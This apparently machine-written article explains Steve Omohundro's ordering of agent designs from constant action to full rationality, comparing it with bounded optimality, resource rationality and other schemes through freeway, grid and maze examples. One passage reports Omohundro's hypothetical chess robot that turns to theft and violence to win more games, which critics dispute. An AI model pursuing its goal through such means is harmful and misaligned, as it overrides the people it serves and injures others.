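# Stages of agent sophistication, from stimulus-response to full rationality

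## What the framework orders and how it defines rational action

Intelligent systems differ in how much computing they do before they act, from a thermostat, which does almost none, to a chess program, which may examine millions of positions before a move. In 2012 Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems was trying to build software that redesigns itself, proposed that these differences follow a rough order. He argued that as the memory and processing available for choosing actions increase from almost nothing, the best available design changes from a fixed action to direct responses, then to learning, deliberation, reasoning about reasoning, self-redesign, and finally what economists call full rationality.

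Full rationality is the standard for every earlier stage, and the theory behind it comes from economics. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, traced the theory to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 work covered gambles with objective odds, such as roulette. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, extended it to cases like a horse race, where people estimate the odds differently. Omohundro admitted that the theory describes human choices poorly, but he expected it to fit self-improving machines much better.

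### A choice between two freeways

*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) uses a commuter's choice between freeways 101 and 280 near San Francisco as its example of a decision under partial information. With some invented figures, the same example can illustrate all the basic terms.

The driver is an agent, a system that receives sensations from an environment and chooses actions. The two possible actions are taking Freeway 280 and taking Freeway 101. The driver's utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, which in this example is minus the minutes on the road. Freeway 280 always takes 45 minutes. Freeway 101 takes 35 when clear and 65 when jammed, and before leaving the house the driver puts the chance of a jam at 40%. The probabilities that an agent or designer assigns to outcomes before any observation, like this one, make up the prior.

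An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For 101 it is 0.6 × (−35) + 0.4 × (−65) = −47. For 280 it is −45. The driver should take 280, which is better by two minutes on average.

Suppose the agent now receives a sensation, a radio report of "clear" or "jammed" that is right four times in five, whatever the traffic. After a report of "clear", the chance of a jam falls from 40% to about 14% and the average trip on 101 falls to 39.3 minutes, which makes 101 the better road. After "jammed", the chance rises to 73% and the average on 101 rises to 56.8 minutes, so 280 is better. "Take 101 if the report is clear, otherwise 280" is a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has sensed so far. This policy averages 41.8 minutes over many days, so the radio saves a little over three minutes a trip.

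Beliefs and goals enter this calculation separately, and Omohundro treats that separation as central to the model. A second driver who has a flight to catch, and for whom any trip longer than 50 minutes is useless, could assign the same probabilities as the first driver and still take 280 after a clear report.

Whether an action is rational depends on its expected success given what the agent has perceived, not on how it turns out. A driver who hears that 101 is clear, takes it and sits in a jam for an hour still chose correctly. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook, make the same point with a pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. They still consider it irrational to step into a busy road without looking, because looking was itself an available action and would have been worth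 the effort, much as listening to the radio is for the driver.

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, uses Israel's Iron Dome missile defense system to show why an agent needs numerical values for outcomes as well as a goal. The goal "Prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" gives the control software no way to decide whether an interception is worth its cost, or which rockets to target when several arrive at once. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars, and many rockets would land harmlessly in a field. The software therefore has to weigh $100,000 against the probability and size of the damage. Omohundro also argues that an agent whose choices fit no utility function is open to exploitation, but that argument is about what pushes agents toward rationality and isn't part of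 the definition.

### The formula and its cost

Omohundro's formula for the rational action at time t runs as follows, with A_t marking the candidate action and the Greek letter σ (sigma) standing for a complete sequence of sensations, from S_1 to S_N:

$$A_t^R(S_1,A_1,\ldots,A_{t-1},S_t)=\underset{A_t}{\operatorname{argmax}}\sum_{S_{t+1},\ldots,S_N}U(\sigma)\,P(\sigma\mid A_1,\ldots,A_{t-1},A_t,A_{t+1}^R,\ldots,A_N^R)$$

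Time runs in steps from 1 to N. At each step the system receives a sensation S_t and then chooses an action A_t. Read aloud, piece by piece:

- The left side is "the rational action at time t, given everything the system has sensed and done so far". The superscript R stands for rational.
- "argmax" is "the choice of A_t that makes the following quantity largest".
- The summation sign is "add up over every possible sequence of sensations from the next step to the last".
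- U(σ) is "the utility of the whole sequence of sensations, past and future".
- P(σ | …) is "the prior probability of that sequence, given the actions already taken, the candidate action now, and rational actions at every later step".

The last item makes the definition recursive, since the best action now depends on the best later actions, which depend on what the system will have sensed by then. A direct computation starts at the final step and works backward.

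In the freeway case, N = 2. The first sensation is the radio report, the first action is the choice of road, and the second sensation is the travel time shown by the dashboard clock on arrival. If the report is "clear", two sequences remain possible on 101: a clear report followed by 35 minutes, with probability 0.48, and a clear report followed by 65 minutes, with probability 0.08. Their weighted utilities add up to −22. On 280 the only sequence is a clear report followed by 45 minutes, with probability 0.56, which gives −25.2. Since −22 is larger, the formula selects 101.

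That calculation didn't need to revise the chance of a jam to 14%. Dividing both totals by 0.56, the probability of hearing "clear", gives −39.3 and −45, the same averages as before, and dividing by the same positive number doesn't change which total is larger. In this sense, Omohundro can describe the formula as including Bayesian inference (revising probabilities in light of evidence), along with search and deliberation. He also notes that defining the model gets subtle once a system can sense and modify its own structure.

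However, computing a rational action in the straightforward way is slow. If S now stands for the number of possible sensations and A for the number of possible actions, computing one action takes O(N·S^N·A^N) steps, where O means "up to a constant factor". Each time step multiplies the number of possible histories by S × A, so N time steps produce S^N·A^N histories, each N steps long.

In a very small world with 10 possible sensations (a one-digit display), 4 actions (the compass directions) and 10 time steps, making one choice takes 10 × 10^10 × 4^10, or about 10^17, operations. A machine that performs a billion operations a second would need more than three years. Doubling the horizon to 20 steps raises the count to about 2 × 10^33, and a machine a billion times faster would then need about 70 million years.

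Computing every answer in advance and storing it is not generally feasible. Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table for chess would need about 35^100 entries, a number with 155 digits. But they also note that a program of a few lines can replace an endless table of square roots. The estimate of the computation required therefore applies only to using the full formula directly. For some tasks, a short program, or even a single fixed action, produces exactly the same choices as the formula.

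### The stages and how the list changed

The sequence covers the range between those easy tasks and the full computation. Omohundro describes systems that approximate rational action as well as their computing resources allow, judged by the standards of whatever shaped them, whether evolution, a company or an engineer. The 2012 version lists seven stages in order of increasing computing resources. The commuter can illustrate most of them.

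- Constant action: the system does the same thing whatever it senses. The driver takes 280 every day.
- Stimulus-response: the action depends only on the current sensation. The driver takes 101 whenever the radio reports it clear.
- Simple learning: the system estimates unknown quantities from experience and lets the estimates guide its action directly. The driver keeps a running average for each road and takes the faster one.
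- Deliberation: the system works out the consequences of alternatives in a model of the world. The driver reasons that a ball game ends at nine and that the crowd will reach 101 soon after.
- Meta-reasoning: the system reasons about which computations to perform and when to stop. The driver decides that ten minutes with the traffic map would cost more time than it could save.
- Self-improvement: the system models its own design and changes it to serve its goals better. A navigation program that rewrote its own route-finding code would be a modest start.
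- Full rationality: the system always takes the action with the highest expected utility, whatever the computing cost.

Only the last stage has its own exact formula. Omohundro described the others in words and with sample environments, so their boundaries are fairly loose, and he has changed where he draws them.

Omohundro's 2007 accounts of self-improving systems included no intermediate stages on the way to rationality. At the Singularity Summit that September, he argued that a system able to change itself will remove the weaknesses that waste its resources, and that this process drives every such system toward rational choice, whether it began as a neural network or a theorem prover. His Stanford talk a month later included some ideas he would need to describe a sequence of stages. He drew a curve of program size against running time and explained why thinking about thinking does not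 go on forever: at some point acting has a higher expected utility than further thought. That autumn's abstract of "The Basic AI Drives", as posted by Self-Aware Systems (2007), describes systems as striving to "approximate" rational economic behavior, but still gives no steps along the way.

The seven stages of 2012 describe which design is best at each level of computing, whereas the 2007 talks describe the direction in which a system changes when it modifies itself. The stages would make sense even if no system ever modified itself, so evidence for either claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

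In the 2012 version, episodic memory, a stored record of particular past events, was part of deliberation, where it supplied material for building models. The 2013 summary also has seven stages, but Omohundro starts from stimulus-response, leaves out constant action, and makes episodic memory a separate stage between simple learning and deliberation. A 2014 slide shows all eight labels along a graph of utility against computational resources. Omohundro presents it in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, directly after the formula and the computation it requires. Neither the summary nor the slide explains why episodic memory is a separate stage. One possible reason is that a driver may remember last Friday's jam and avoid Highway 101 this Friday without any model of why Fridays are bad. But the formula doesn't determine whether this ability should be a separate stage, so it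 seems safer to treat the number of stages as a matter of descriptive convenience.

### What other orderings rank by

Several better-known schemes also line up agents or minds from simple to sophisticated, and their levels look enough like Omohundro's to invite confusion.

Most students of AI first meet the textbook classification by Russell and Norvig. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) summarizes its five types. Simple reflex agents apply condition-action rules to the current perception. Model-based agents keep an internal record of the state of the world, goal-based agents search and plan, utility-based agents compare outcomes by a utility function, and learning agents improve with experience. The classification ranks agents by what their programs contain. Learning fits awkwardly into such a ranking, and lecture slides at George Mason University instead list four types in order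 of generality and note that all of them can become learning agents. Omohundro treats learning as a stage, which a system reaches when it has the resources to learn.

Ranking agents by program structure can give the opposite order from ranking them by the computing resources they need. Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) place the agent that looks up every answer in a table at the simple end of the scale, below the reflex agent. That is fair by structure, but the table for chess would need so much memory that a ranking by memory would put this agent at the other end.

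In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) sorts creatures into a four-floor "Tower of Generate-and-Test" according to how they test their options. Darwinian creatures have wired-in behavior, and natural selection tests the whole organism. Skinnerian creatures try out actions one by one and repeat those that bring reward. Popperian creatures first test actions in an inner model of their surroundings, so a bad idea can fail without killing the creature. Gregorian creatures add tools that others have designed, above all words, to that inner model. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, follows the scheme into Dennett's books of 1995 and 1996.

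The middle floors match simple learning and deliberation quite closely. The top floor has no counterpart in Omohundro's list, where a system grows more capable through its own computing and culture plays no part. Dennett called his tower outrageously oversimplified from the start, and Dennett (2019) conceded to a critic that he had said too little about how evolution could get from one kind of creature to the next. Omohundro's sequence has a similar gap, because it compares the best designs at successive levels of computing without explaining how a lineage would move between them.

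Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, divided minds into three layers in *Evolvable Biologically Plausible Visual Architectures* (2001). Reactive mechanisms respond immediately to what they detect, deliberative mechanisms consider and compare possible actions, and meta-management monitors and partly controls the system's own processes. An insect may have only the reactive layer, while adult humans appear to have all three running at the same time. The upper layers can change the reactive layer indirectly, through training, as when a learner follows instructions and practices until driving becomes a skill.

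| Ordering | Levels, lowest first | What it ranks by | How the levels relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Constant action, stimulus-response, simple learning, episodic memory, deliberation, meta-reasoning, self-improvement, full rationality | Computation the system can afford | Each is the best design at some level of resources |
| Russell and Norvig | Simple reflex, model-based, goal-based, utility-based | Structure of the agent program | Later types are more general; any type can also learn |
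| Dennett | Darwinian, Skinnerian, Popperian, Gregorian | How the creature tests its options | Each kind is a subset of the one before |
| Sloman | Reactive, deliberative, meta-management | Function and evolutionary age | Layers coexist in one mind |

Given Sloman's picture, a stage name such as "deliberation" is best read as naming the most demanding thing a system does, with simpler mechanisms still at work underneath. A commuter who deliberates about the route, for example, still brakes by reflex.

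He also doubted that a single ranking is the right goal. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) recommends comparing designs as a good consumer report does, by their strengths and weaknesses under various conditions. A former doctoral student of his, writing as luccogzest, argues in *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* that a mechanism for scheduling deliberation makes new kinds of activity possible, so a system that has one is not farther along some scale than a system without one.

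Omohundro can accept most of this because he ranks designs by one score, expected utility under a fixed utility function and prior, and that score can rise smoothly while the designs that achieve it change abruptly. The other axis of his graph, computational resources, is a harder problem because it includes memory and processing steps, which can be traded for each other. As Omohundro observed at Stanford, a program that stores every answer in a table needs huge space and very little time. Putting all designs in a single order therefore requires an exchange rate between memory and time, and where memory is plentiful and time is short, a large table of responses may beat a small program that deliberates.

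## How a computing limit selects a design

Omohundro defines a rationally shaped system as the design with the highest expected utility for its shaper among those that fit a computing limit. The shaper is whatever selects the design, whether evolution, a company or an engineer. He compares the possible designs directly, without setting how much memory is worth a given amount of time. He wanted a standard this strict because there are endless ways to fall short of full rationality, and many of them, such as wanting to be wrong about the world, don't help us understand real animals or machines.

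### Choosing among affordable machines

He models the shaped system as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state is all that the machine retains of its past. Two functions fix its behavior. The transition function T gives the next state for each combination of current state and sensation, and the action function A gives the action that the machine takes in each state. The machine starts in state x_0. When the sensation S_1 arrives, T gives the new state x_1, A gives the action for that state, and the cycle repeats. (In Omohundro's own numbering every action lags one sensation behind, which looks like a slip.)

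The class C contains every pair of functions that the computing limit allows. The shaper picks from it as follows, with σ again standing for a complete sequence of sensations:

$$\underset{(A,T)\in C}{\operatorname{argmax}}\sum_{S_1,\ldots,S_N}U(\sigma)\,P(\sigma\mid A(x_1),\ldots,A(x_N))$$

The sum is again an expected utility, but it is now calculated for a whole machine from the actions it would take, and the shaper chooses the machine with the largest total. U and P belong to the shaper, and the machine need not represent either. The earlier formula for rational action was used to choose one action at a time, based on everything sensed so far, whereas the shaper chooses a machine once, before any sensation arrives, and that choice has to serve for the machine's whole life.

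The commuter's problem is small enough to list every candidate. Suppose the radio now gives a report on only half of all mornings. There are three sensations ("clear", "jammed" and silence), two actions (101 and 280) and, say, two internal states. The transition function assigns a next state to each of the six combinations of state and sensation, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible transition functions. The action function assigns a road to each state, so there are 2^2 = 4 possible action functions. Together they give 64 × 4 = 256 machines.

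When started from a fixed state, 146 of these take the same road every day. Another 12 respond only to the morning's radio. In the other 98, one bit of information about the past can affect the choice. For example, one of these 98 takes 101 after "clear", takes 280 after "jammed", and repeats the previous day's choice on silent mornings.

The best machine depends on the prior. With the travel times and probabilities used earlier, and traffic that is independent from day to day, the best machine takes 101 after "clear" and 280 otherwise. It averages 43.4 minutes, against 45 for always taking 280. Repeating yesterday's choice on mornings without a report would do worse, at 44.0 minutes. But if traffic stays the same for months, because of roadworks, say, an old report is as good as a new one, and the machine that repeats its last choice is the best of the 256, at 41.8 minutes. So a change in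 the shaper's beliefs, with no change in the computing limit, can change the best design from stimulus-response to one with memory.

Adding a third state lengthens the list of machines from 256 to 157,464. For a world with ten sensations and four actions, there are about 10^106 machines with ten states.

### Limits and prices

Raising the limit only adds machines to the list. If the larger class C′ includes everything in C, the best machine in C is still available, so the shaper can do at least as well as before:

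$$\max_{(A,T)\in C'}\text{expected utility}\;\ge\;\max_{(A,T)\in C}\text{expected utility}$$

Omohundro's version of the argument is that excess resources can always be left unused. This is sound, but it applies only to expected utility as the shaper calculates it. Once the computing limit allowed enough memory, a shaper who wrongly expected traffic to stay the same for months would choose the machine that repeats its last choice, and the commuter's actual average would worsen from 43.4 minutes to 44.0.

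The argument also assumes that the environment stays the same while the agent's limit rises, which may be false if the environment contains other agents whose limits are rising too. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, discusses such a case using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. When agents with unlimited computing play it for a known number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Abraham Neyman found that if both players are finite automata with few enough states relative to the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium with almost full cooperation. Giving both players more memory can therefore leave both worse off.

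Limiting computation differs from penalizing its use, though Omohundro tends to treat them as the same, as when he writes of computation that is "severely restricted (or very costly)". The philosopher Thomas Icard distinguishes them in *Resource Rationality* (2023). He describes one approach that rules out every program above a fixed computing limit and ignores how much computation the rest use, and another that scores each program by its performance minus a penalty for the computation it uses.

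Russell and Subramanian's main example, a machine that reads handwritten zip codes and sorts letters, shows why the distinction matters. In their simulations, a neural network that runs for t seconds reads a fraction 1 − e^(−0.9t) of zip codes correctly. The last column below includes an invented penalty of 0.05 per second, on a scale where a correctly sorted letter scores 1.

| Running time | Accuracy | Accuracy minus time charge |
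|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 2 seconds | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 3 seconds | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 4 seconds | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 5 seconds | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 20 seconds | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that with a fixed deadline and no penalty for time, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes before the deadline. A later deadline never lowers the best program's accuracy. With a constant penalty per second, the best program is the procedure with the highest accuracy minus total penalty, which here is the three-second network.

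Even so, if a design is penalized only for the seconds it actually uses, making slower networks available does no harm, since the designer can still install the three-second one. The best net value falls only if unused capacity also reduces it, as when a larger brain needs more food or a larger chip costs more to buy. The rule that more computing never hurts therefore holds only if there is no penalty for unused capacity.

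In games, a penalty on computation can eliminate every equilibrium as well as lower the players' scores. Icard's example is Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train, with each man choosing between Canterbury and Dover. Each could exploit a predictable choice by the other, so the only equilibrium has both choosing at random. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass observed that if randomizing is penalized and fixed choices are not, no equilibrium remains, because each player would rather switch to some fixed choice.

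### From examples to a progression

Omohundro's central claim is that rationally shaped systems follow "a natural progression" of designs as their resources increase, though he allows that the details depend on the environment. He supports the claim by describing simple environments in which different designs are best: constant action, stimulus-response, simple learning, and deliberation.

These are four different environments, but the inference requires a single one in which the best design changes in the right order as computing increases. In his example for constant action, the agent lives on a line with a reward at the left end, so it should always move left. A larger computer would not improve on this, so the progression in that environment stops at its first stage. He gives no example environment for meta-reasoning or self-improvement.

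A direct test would hold the utility function and the prior fixed, enlarge the class C step by step, and record which design does best at each size. The example of the commuter with months of roadworks shows that at least the early stages can appear in order. A one-state machine can only take 280 every day. A two-state machine restricted to the current report does better, and one that also uses memory does better still.

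Tic-tac-toe gives a different result. Suppose the shaper knows the rules and knows that the opponent never makes a mistake. An agent with almost no computing time can use a few stored responses, such as taking the center when it is free. An agent with plenty of time can play perfectly by searching every continuation, since the players can fill the board in at most 9! = 362,880 orders. Simple learning, which should come between the two, never appears because the environment has nothing unknown to learn. If the opponent had habits that the shaper didn't know about, learning would be useful again. Whether learning belongs in the sequence depends on what the shaper doesn't know as well as on how much the agent can compute.

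Chess programs improve by playing against themselves, even though the rules of chess are fully known. Everything they learn this way already follows from the rules, but calculating it directly would take too long. Omohundro's description of simple learning covers quantities unknown to the shaper, and a fully rational shaper would already have worked out every consequence of the rules. This use of learning therefore makes sense mainly because real shapers have computing limits too.

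Human chess may fit Omohundro's order better. In *Humans* (2019), the psychologist Tom Griffiths contrasts Garry Kasparov, who could evaluate perhaps three moves a second, with IBM's Deep Blue, which could evaluate vastly more and won their 1997 match. Kasparov searched less, so he presumably relied more on experience. This is weak evidence, though, because moves per second measure only one part of what a brain computes.

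Another problem is that the formula selects functions, and a function can have many implementations. A machine that looks up its next state in a table and one that works it out by search are the same automaton if they always arrive at the same state. So we cannot tell from the formula alone whether the winning design deliberates. That depends on which implementations the theorist counts as feasible when specifying C.

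### Bounded optimality and resource rationality

Seventeen years before Omohundro's account, Russell and Subramanian defined a very similar standard that makes the implementation explicit. They distinguish an agent function, which assigns an action to every history of sensations, from the program that produces those actions and the machine that runs the program. Perfect rationality requires the best function, even if no program can produce its actions in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would eventually find the best move, but it would run out of time and lose.

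A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program its machine can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\underset{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Here l is a program, 𝓛_M is the set of programs that the machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of running l on M across a set of environments **E**. For tournament chess on a computer with eight megabytes of program memory, 𝓛_M contains 2 to the power of about 67 million programs, a number with some 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected score, so the standard is always attainable, even if nobody knows which program meets it.

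Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for the mail sorter. They found that if the next letter may arrive at any moment, it is often best to run several networks in sequence, starting with a fast, crude one, so that some answer is always ready. In their simulation, the best sequence beat the best single network by about 7% at six letters a minute on the same hardware. They concluded that a bounded agent should probably have a range of default behaviors, from simple to sophisticated. The best design for a single level of computing may therefore combine procedures that Omohundro assigns to different stages, much as Sloman's layers coexist in one mind.

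They also speculated that on a very small machine, a slight increase in speed or memory may change the best program completely, while on a very powerful one, perfect rationality becomes feasible. Between these extremes, they expected good designs to remain stable over a fairly wide range of machines, as long as the designs don't have to be exactly optimal. If they are right, the design may need to change only a few times over much of the range between a thermostat and full rationality.

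Psychologists have since applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, begin with the best mind that a given brain could implement, judged over a whole lifetime. Since nobody can calculate that, they also define the best heuristic, or mental shortcut, for a single kind of decision. It is the one with the highest expected utility minus the expected opportunity cost of the time and mental resources it uses, since attention given to one decision is not available for later ones.

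In their view, people almost never solve this problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and lifelong learning have already given them a usable heuristic. A more recent summary, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), is less careful about who does the optimizing. It describes cognitive costs as part of the agent's own utility function and has agents choose their policies with those costs in mind. Taken literally, this would require a person to find the best way of thinking before starting to think, which may be harder than the original decision.

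| Account | What the optimizer chooses | How computation enters | Who optimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Transition and action functions of a finite automaton | As a limit on the class of candidates | A fully rational shaper |
| Russell and Subramanian | A program for a given machine | Through the machine's limits and the effects of delay | The agent's designer |
| Lieder and Griffiths | A heuristic that a given brain can carry out | As an opportunity cost, subtracted from utility | Evolution, development and lifelong learning |

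### Who shapes the shaper?

Omohundro's shaper is fully rational, but he had found that full rationality takes too much computation to be practical. His definition moves this computation from the agent to the shaper and increases it. In the world with ten sensations, four actions and ten time steps, an unlimited agent needs about 10^17 operations to choose an action by the direct method. A shaper that checked every ten-state machine would have to evaluate 10^10 sequences of sensations for each of 10^106 candidates. If the shaper is also limited, some further shaper must have selected it, and the same question arises about that shaper.

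Icard replies that nobody has to perform the optimization. The formula is a standard that a theorist applies from outside, and an agent can score well on it without considering it. This ends the regress for anyone who only wants to grade designs. But Omohundro also expects evolution, economies and engineers to produce systems close to the optimum, and that depends on whether any real process can find it. Icard cites an argument by Rich and colleagues that evolution faces the same computational difficulty as an individual would. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who favors bounded optimality as a goal, concedes that designing a provably optimal agent is usually intractable, and that it isn't obvious which problems a designer should expect the agent to face.

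In small cases, a limited designer can find the best design. Given 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, there are about a trillion sequences in order of increasing accuracy. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best one in about 1.3 million steps. They also allow for a designer who has to learn how good the networks are. If each learned procedure comes within 0.02 of the best of its kind, and each estimate of quality is accurate to within 0.01, the finished program will very probably fall short of the optimum by no more than 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. They also describe a single program that, on a machine four times as fast, does at least as well under any schedule of deadlines as a program tailored to that schedule, as long as it receives a signal when time is up. These results are for a simple kind of agent in an environment whose statistics don't change, but they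 show that a shaper can come close to the optimum without being fully rational.

Omohundro remarks that effective shapers can be less computationally complex than the systems they shape. He gives no argument for this, but natural selection seems to be a good example, since it needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, and it has produced brains. Such a shaper doesn't compare all the machines in C, though, and may settle on a design that is only better than similar designs. If simple shapers are the usual case, the formula gives an upper bound on how good their designs can be, and we would need evidence to know how close they come to it.

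### Allen and Wallach's objections

Colin Allen, a philosopher, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology, question the scale itself in a commentary that appeared with Omohundro's 2012 account. They argue that nobody knows the computational power of the human brain, or even of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons but may have over a thousand kinds of receptor whose functions are mostly unknown. They add that raw computing power has no direct relationship to intelligent behavior, which depends heavily on how the parts fit together. IBM's quiz-playing system Watson had enormous computing power but, in their judgment, less adaptive intelligence than a squirrel.

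Omohundro has a partial answer to the point about arrangement, because his shaper has already chosen the best arrangement at each level of computing. With that answer the definition still holds, but it is less closely connected to real systems, which may be badly arranged. Computation in animals is also still difficult to measure.

The squirrel example also raises doubts about the stages. Omohundro says that advanced animals reason deliberatively but offers no test for it. Allen and Wallach ask whether a squirrel is a learner or a reasoner, and how anyone would recognize a self-improving one. *C. elegans* can learn too, so the learning stage may have to cover everything from a worm to a squirrel. Squirrels also do badly on roads. A defender could reply, consistently with the definition, that natural selection shaped them for a world without cars. But if a theorist may adjust the prior after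 every failure, no behavior could count against the theory.

Allen and Wallach also criticize Omohundro's wider argument in their commentary. They consider the claim that natural selection makes each generation more rational untestable, and they cite cooperation, even among bacteria, as evidence against treating self-interested utility maximization as the best model of evolution. They also reject his thought experiment about a chess robot that turns to theft and violence to win more games because, they say, he assumes machines will do whatever they can do. But they agree with him that machines need careful design.

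Their most damaging objection is to Omohundro's phrase "as rational as possible". Simple heuristics, discovered by studying real organisms, may work better in typical environments than cumbersome optimization. If the phrase merely means that organisms use whatever works, they write, his thesis has "no teeth", "predicting nothing but allowing everything".

The charge is fair as long as the class of machines, the utility function and the prior are left open. Specifying all three before looking at behavior, roughly as resource-rational analysis does, gives the idea some testable content. Lieder and Griffiths describe tasks in which people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right and earn rewards for speed and accuracy. Bogacz and colleagues calculated how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn the most per second. Holmes and Cohen found that people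 gather more than this, so the prediction failed to some extent. Lieder and Griffiths would normally respond to such a gap by revising their assumptions about the task or the mind's limits and deriving a new prediction. This could turn into the endless adjustment that Allen and Wallach objected to, unless the revised assumptions also fit behavior that wasn't used to revise them.

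## Constant-action and stimulus-response systems

The designs at the two lowest stages are small enough to write out in full. A constant action is fully rational in Omohundro's world on a line, which has a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right. He measures a task's complexity by the least computing needed to act fully rationally, and few tasks could be less complex than this one.

A constant action can also be the best design the shaper has the resources to build, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the line, with a reward (worth +1) at one end and a punishment (worth −1) at the other, and the reward is on the left 60% of the time. Always moving left then earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If a lamp marks the rewarded end, an agent that heads for the lamp earns 1, so a light sensor is worth 0.8 to the shaper. But if the reward is on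 the left 99% of the time, always moving left earns 0.98, and the sensor is worth only 0.02, which may not justify the resources it requires.

### Nine responses on a grid

For the stimulus-response stage, Omohundro's example is a finite two-dimensional grid with a reward at the origin and punishment around the outskirts. The agent senses only whether its x and y coordinates are negative, zero or positive, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible sensations. If it can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, the following table takes it to the origin by a shortest route from any cell:

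| | x negative | x zero | x positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y positive** | south | south | south |
| **y zero** | east | stay | west |
| **y negative** | north | north | north |

Each of the nine entries can hold any of the five actions, so there are 5^9 = 1,953,125 possible tables. Five of them are constant-action systems, with the same action in every entry. Sixteen always take a shortest route, because each of the four corner entries has two good moves (from the northeast, for example, both south and west bring the agent closer) and the other five entries have only one. A shaper with a laptop could test all the tables, and any one of them fits in 21 bits of memory.

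The agent can use four rules instead of a table of responses: go south if y is positive, north if y is negative, and when y is zero, go west if x is positive or east if x is negative. Botti describes reflex agents as doing nothing when no rule matches, which is the right response at the origin.

These nine responses work on a grid of any size. An agent that sensed its exact coordinates on a 101 × 101 grid and had a separate entry for each cell would need 10,201 entries and do no better. Nine are enough because the sensors pick up only the distinctions that matter for the choice. David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, considers finding such cues one of the hardest problems for designers of simple robots. For a robot that has to go through doors, a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable positions may be enough to identify a door, as long as the robot stays upright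 and it doesn't encounter a new kind of door.

### Two junctions that look alike

A stimulus-response system cannot act reliably when the same sensation calls for different actions at different times. Suppose a maze has two junctions that look identical, where the first needs a left turn, the second needs a right turn, and an error ends the trial. An agent that always turns the same way will fail at one of them. An agent that flips a coin at each junction succeeds one time in four. Weighting the coin doesn't help, because if the probability of turning left is p, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. An agent with one bit of memory can always succeed by recording whether it has passed the first junction.

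In a maze with ten identical junctions that require alternating left and right turns, an agent that flips a coin at each junction succeeds on average once in 1,024 trials, while an agent with one bit of memory can succeed every time. Strictly speaking, Omohundro's definition excludes the coin-flipping agent, because his action function gives only one action for each state. Generating pseudorandom numbers also takes memory, so an agent without memory would need a physical source of noise.

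Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out how much reward agents can lose by having no memory. In the problems they studied, different states of the environment may look the same to the agent. A memoryless policy assigns each observation an action or a set of probabilities for the actions.

Their main example has two states that look identical and two actions. In each state, one action gives a payoff of R and moves the environment to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the state unchanged. The rewarded action is different in each state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by a discount factor γ (gamma), which is less than 1. The last column below uses R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

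| Policy | Total discounted payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for an agent that can see the state | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternating between the two actions | At worst −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Flipping a fair coin | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always taking the same action | At best R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then repeats a mistake forever. Singh and colleagues point out that confusing just two states can therefore make an agent's loss arbitrarily large. The size of the loss depends partly on the units of reward, since doubling R doubles every loss. The ranking in the table is more informative, and it holds whenever γ is above one half.

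They exclude alternation from the policies they study because it requires a memory of elapsed time, and if they allowed that, they would have no clear reason to exclude other uses of memory. They concede that their only reason for the restriction is "computational economics", which is also Omohundro's reason for treating stimulus-response as a stage.

Without memory, there may also be no policy that is best from every starting point. In another example from Singh and colleagues, making an action more likely raises the expected payoff from one observation and lowers it from another. They recommend maximizing the average payoff per step. Omohundro's shaper can already choose between memoryless policies, because its prior gives the probability of each starting point.

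A memoryless policy takes little computation to run but can be hard to find. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best one is NP-hard, so every known method can take impractically long on large problems. It also reports that memoryless policies often perform fairly well in practice. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan (1994), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, present a method for learning policies that make random choices. They describe it as computationally tractable, though a tractable method may find a good policy rather than the best one. The alternative is to use memory to estimate the hidden state, but Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, call such methods "notoriously expensive".

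### Robots without a central model

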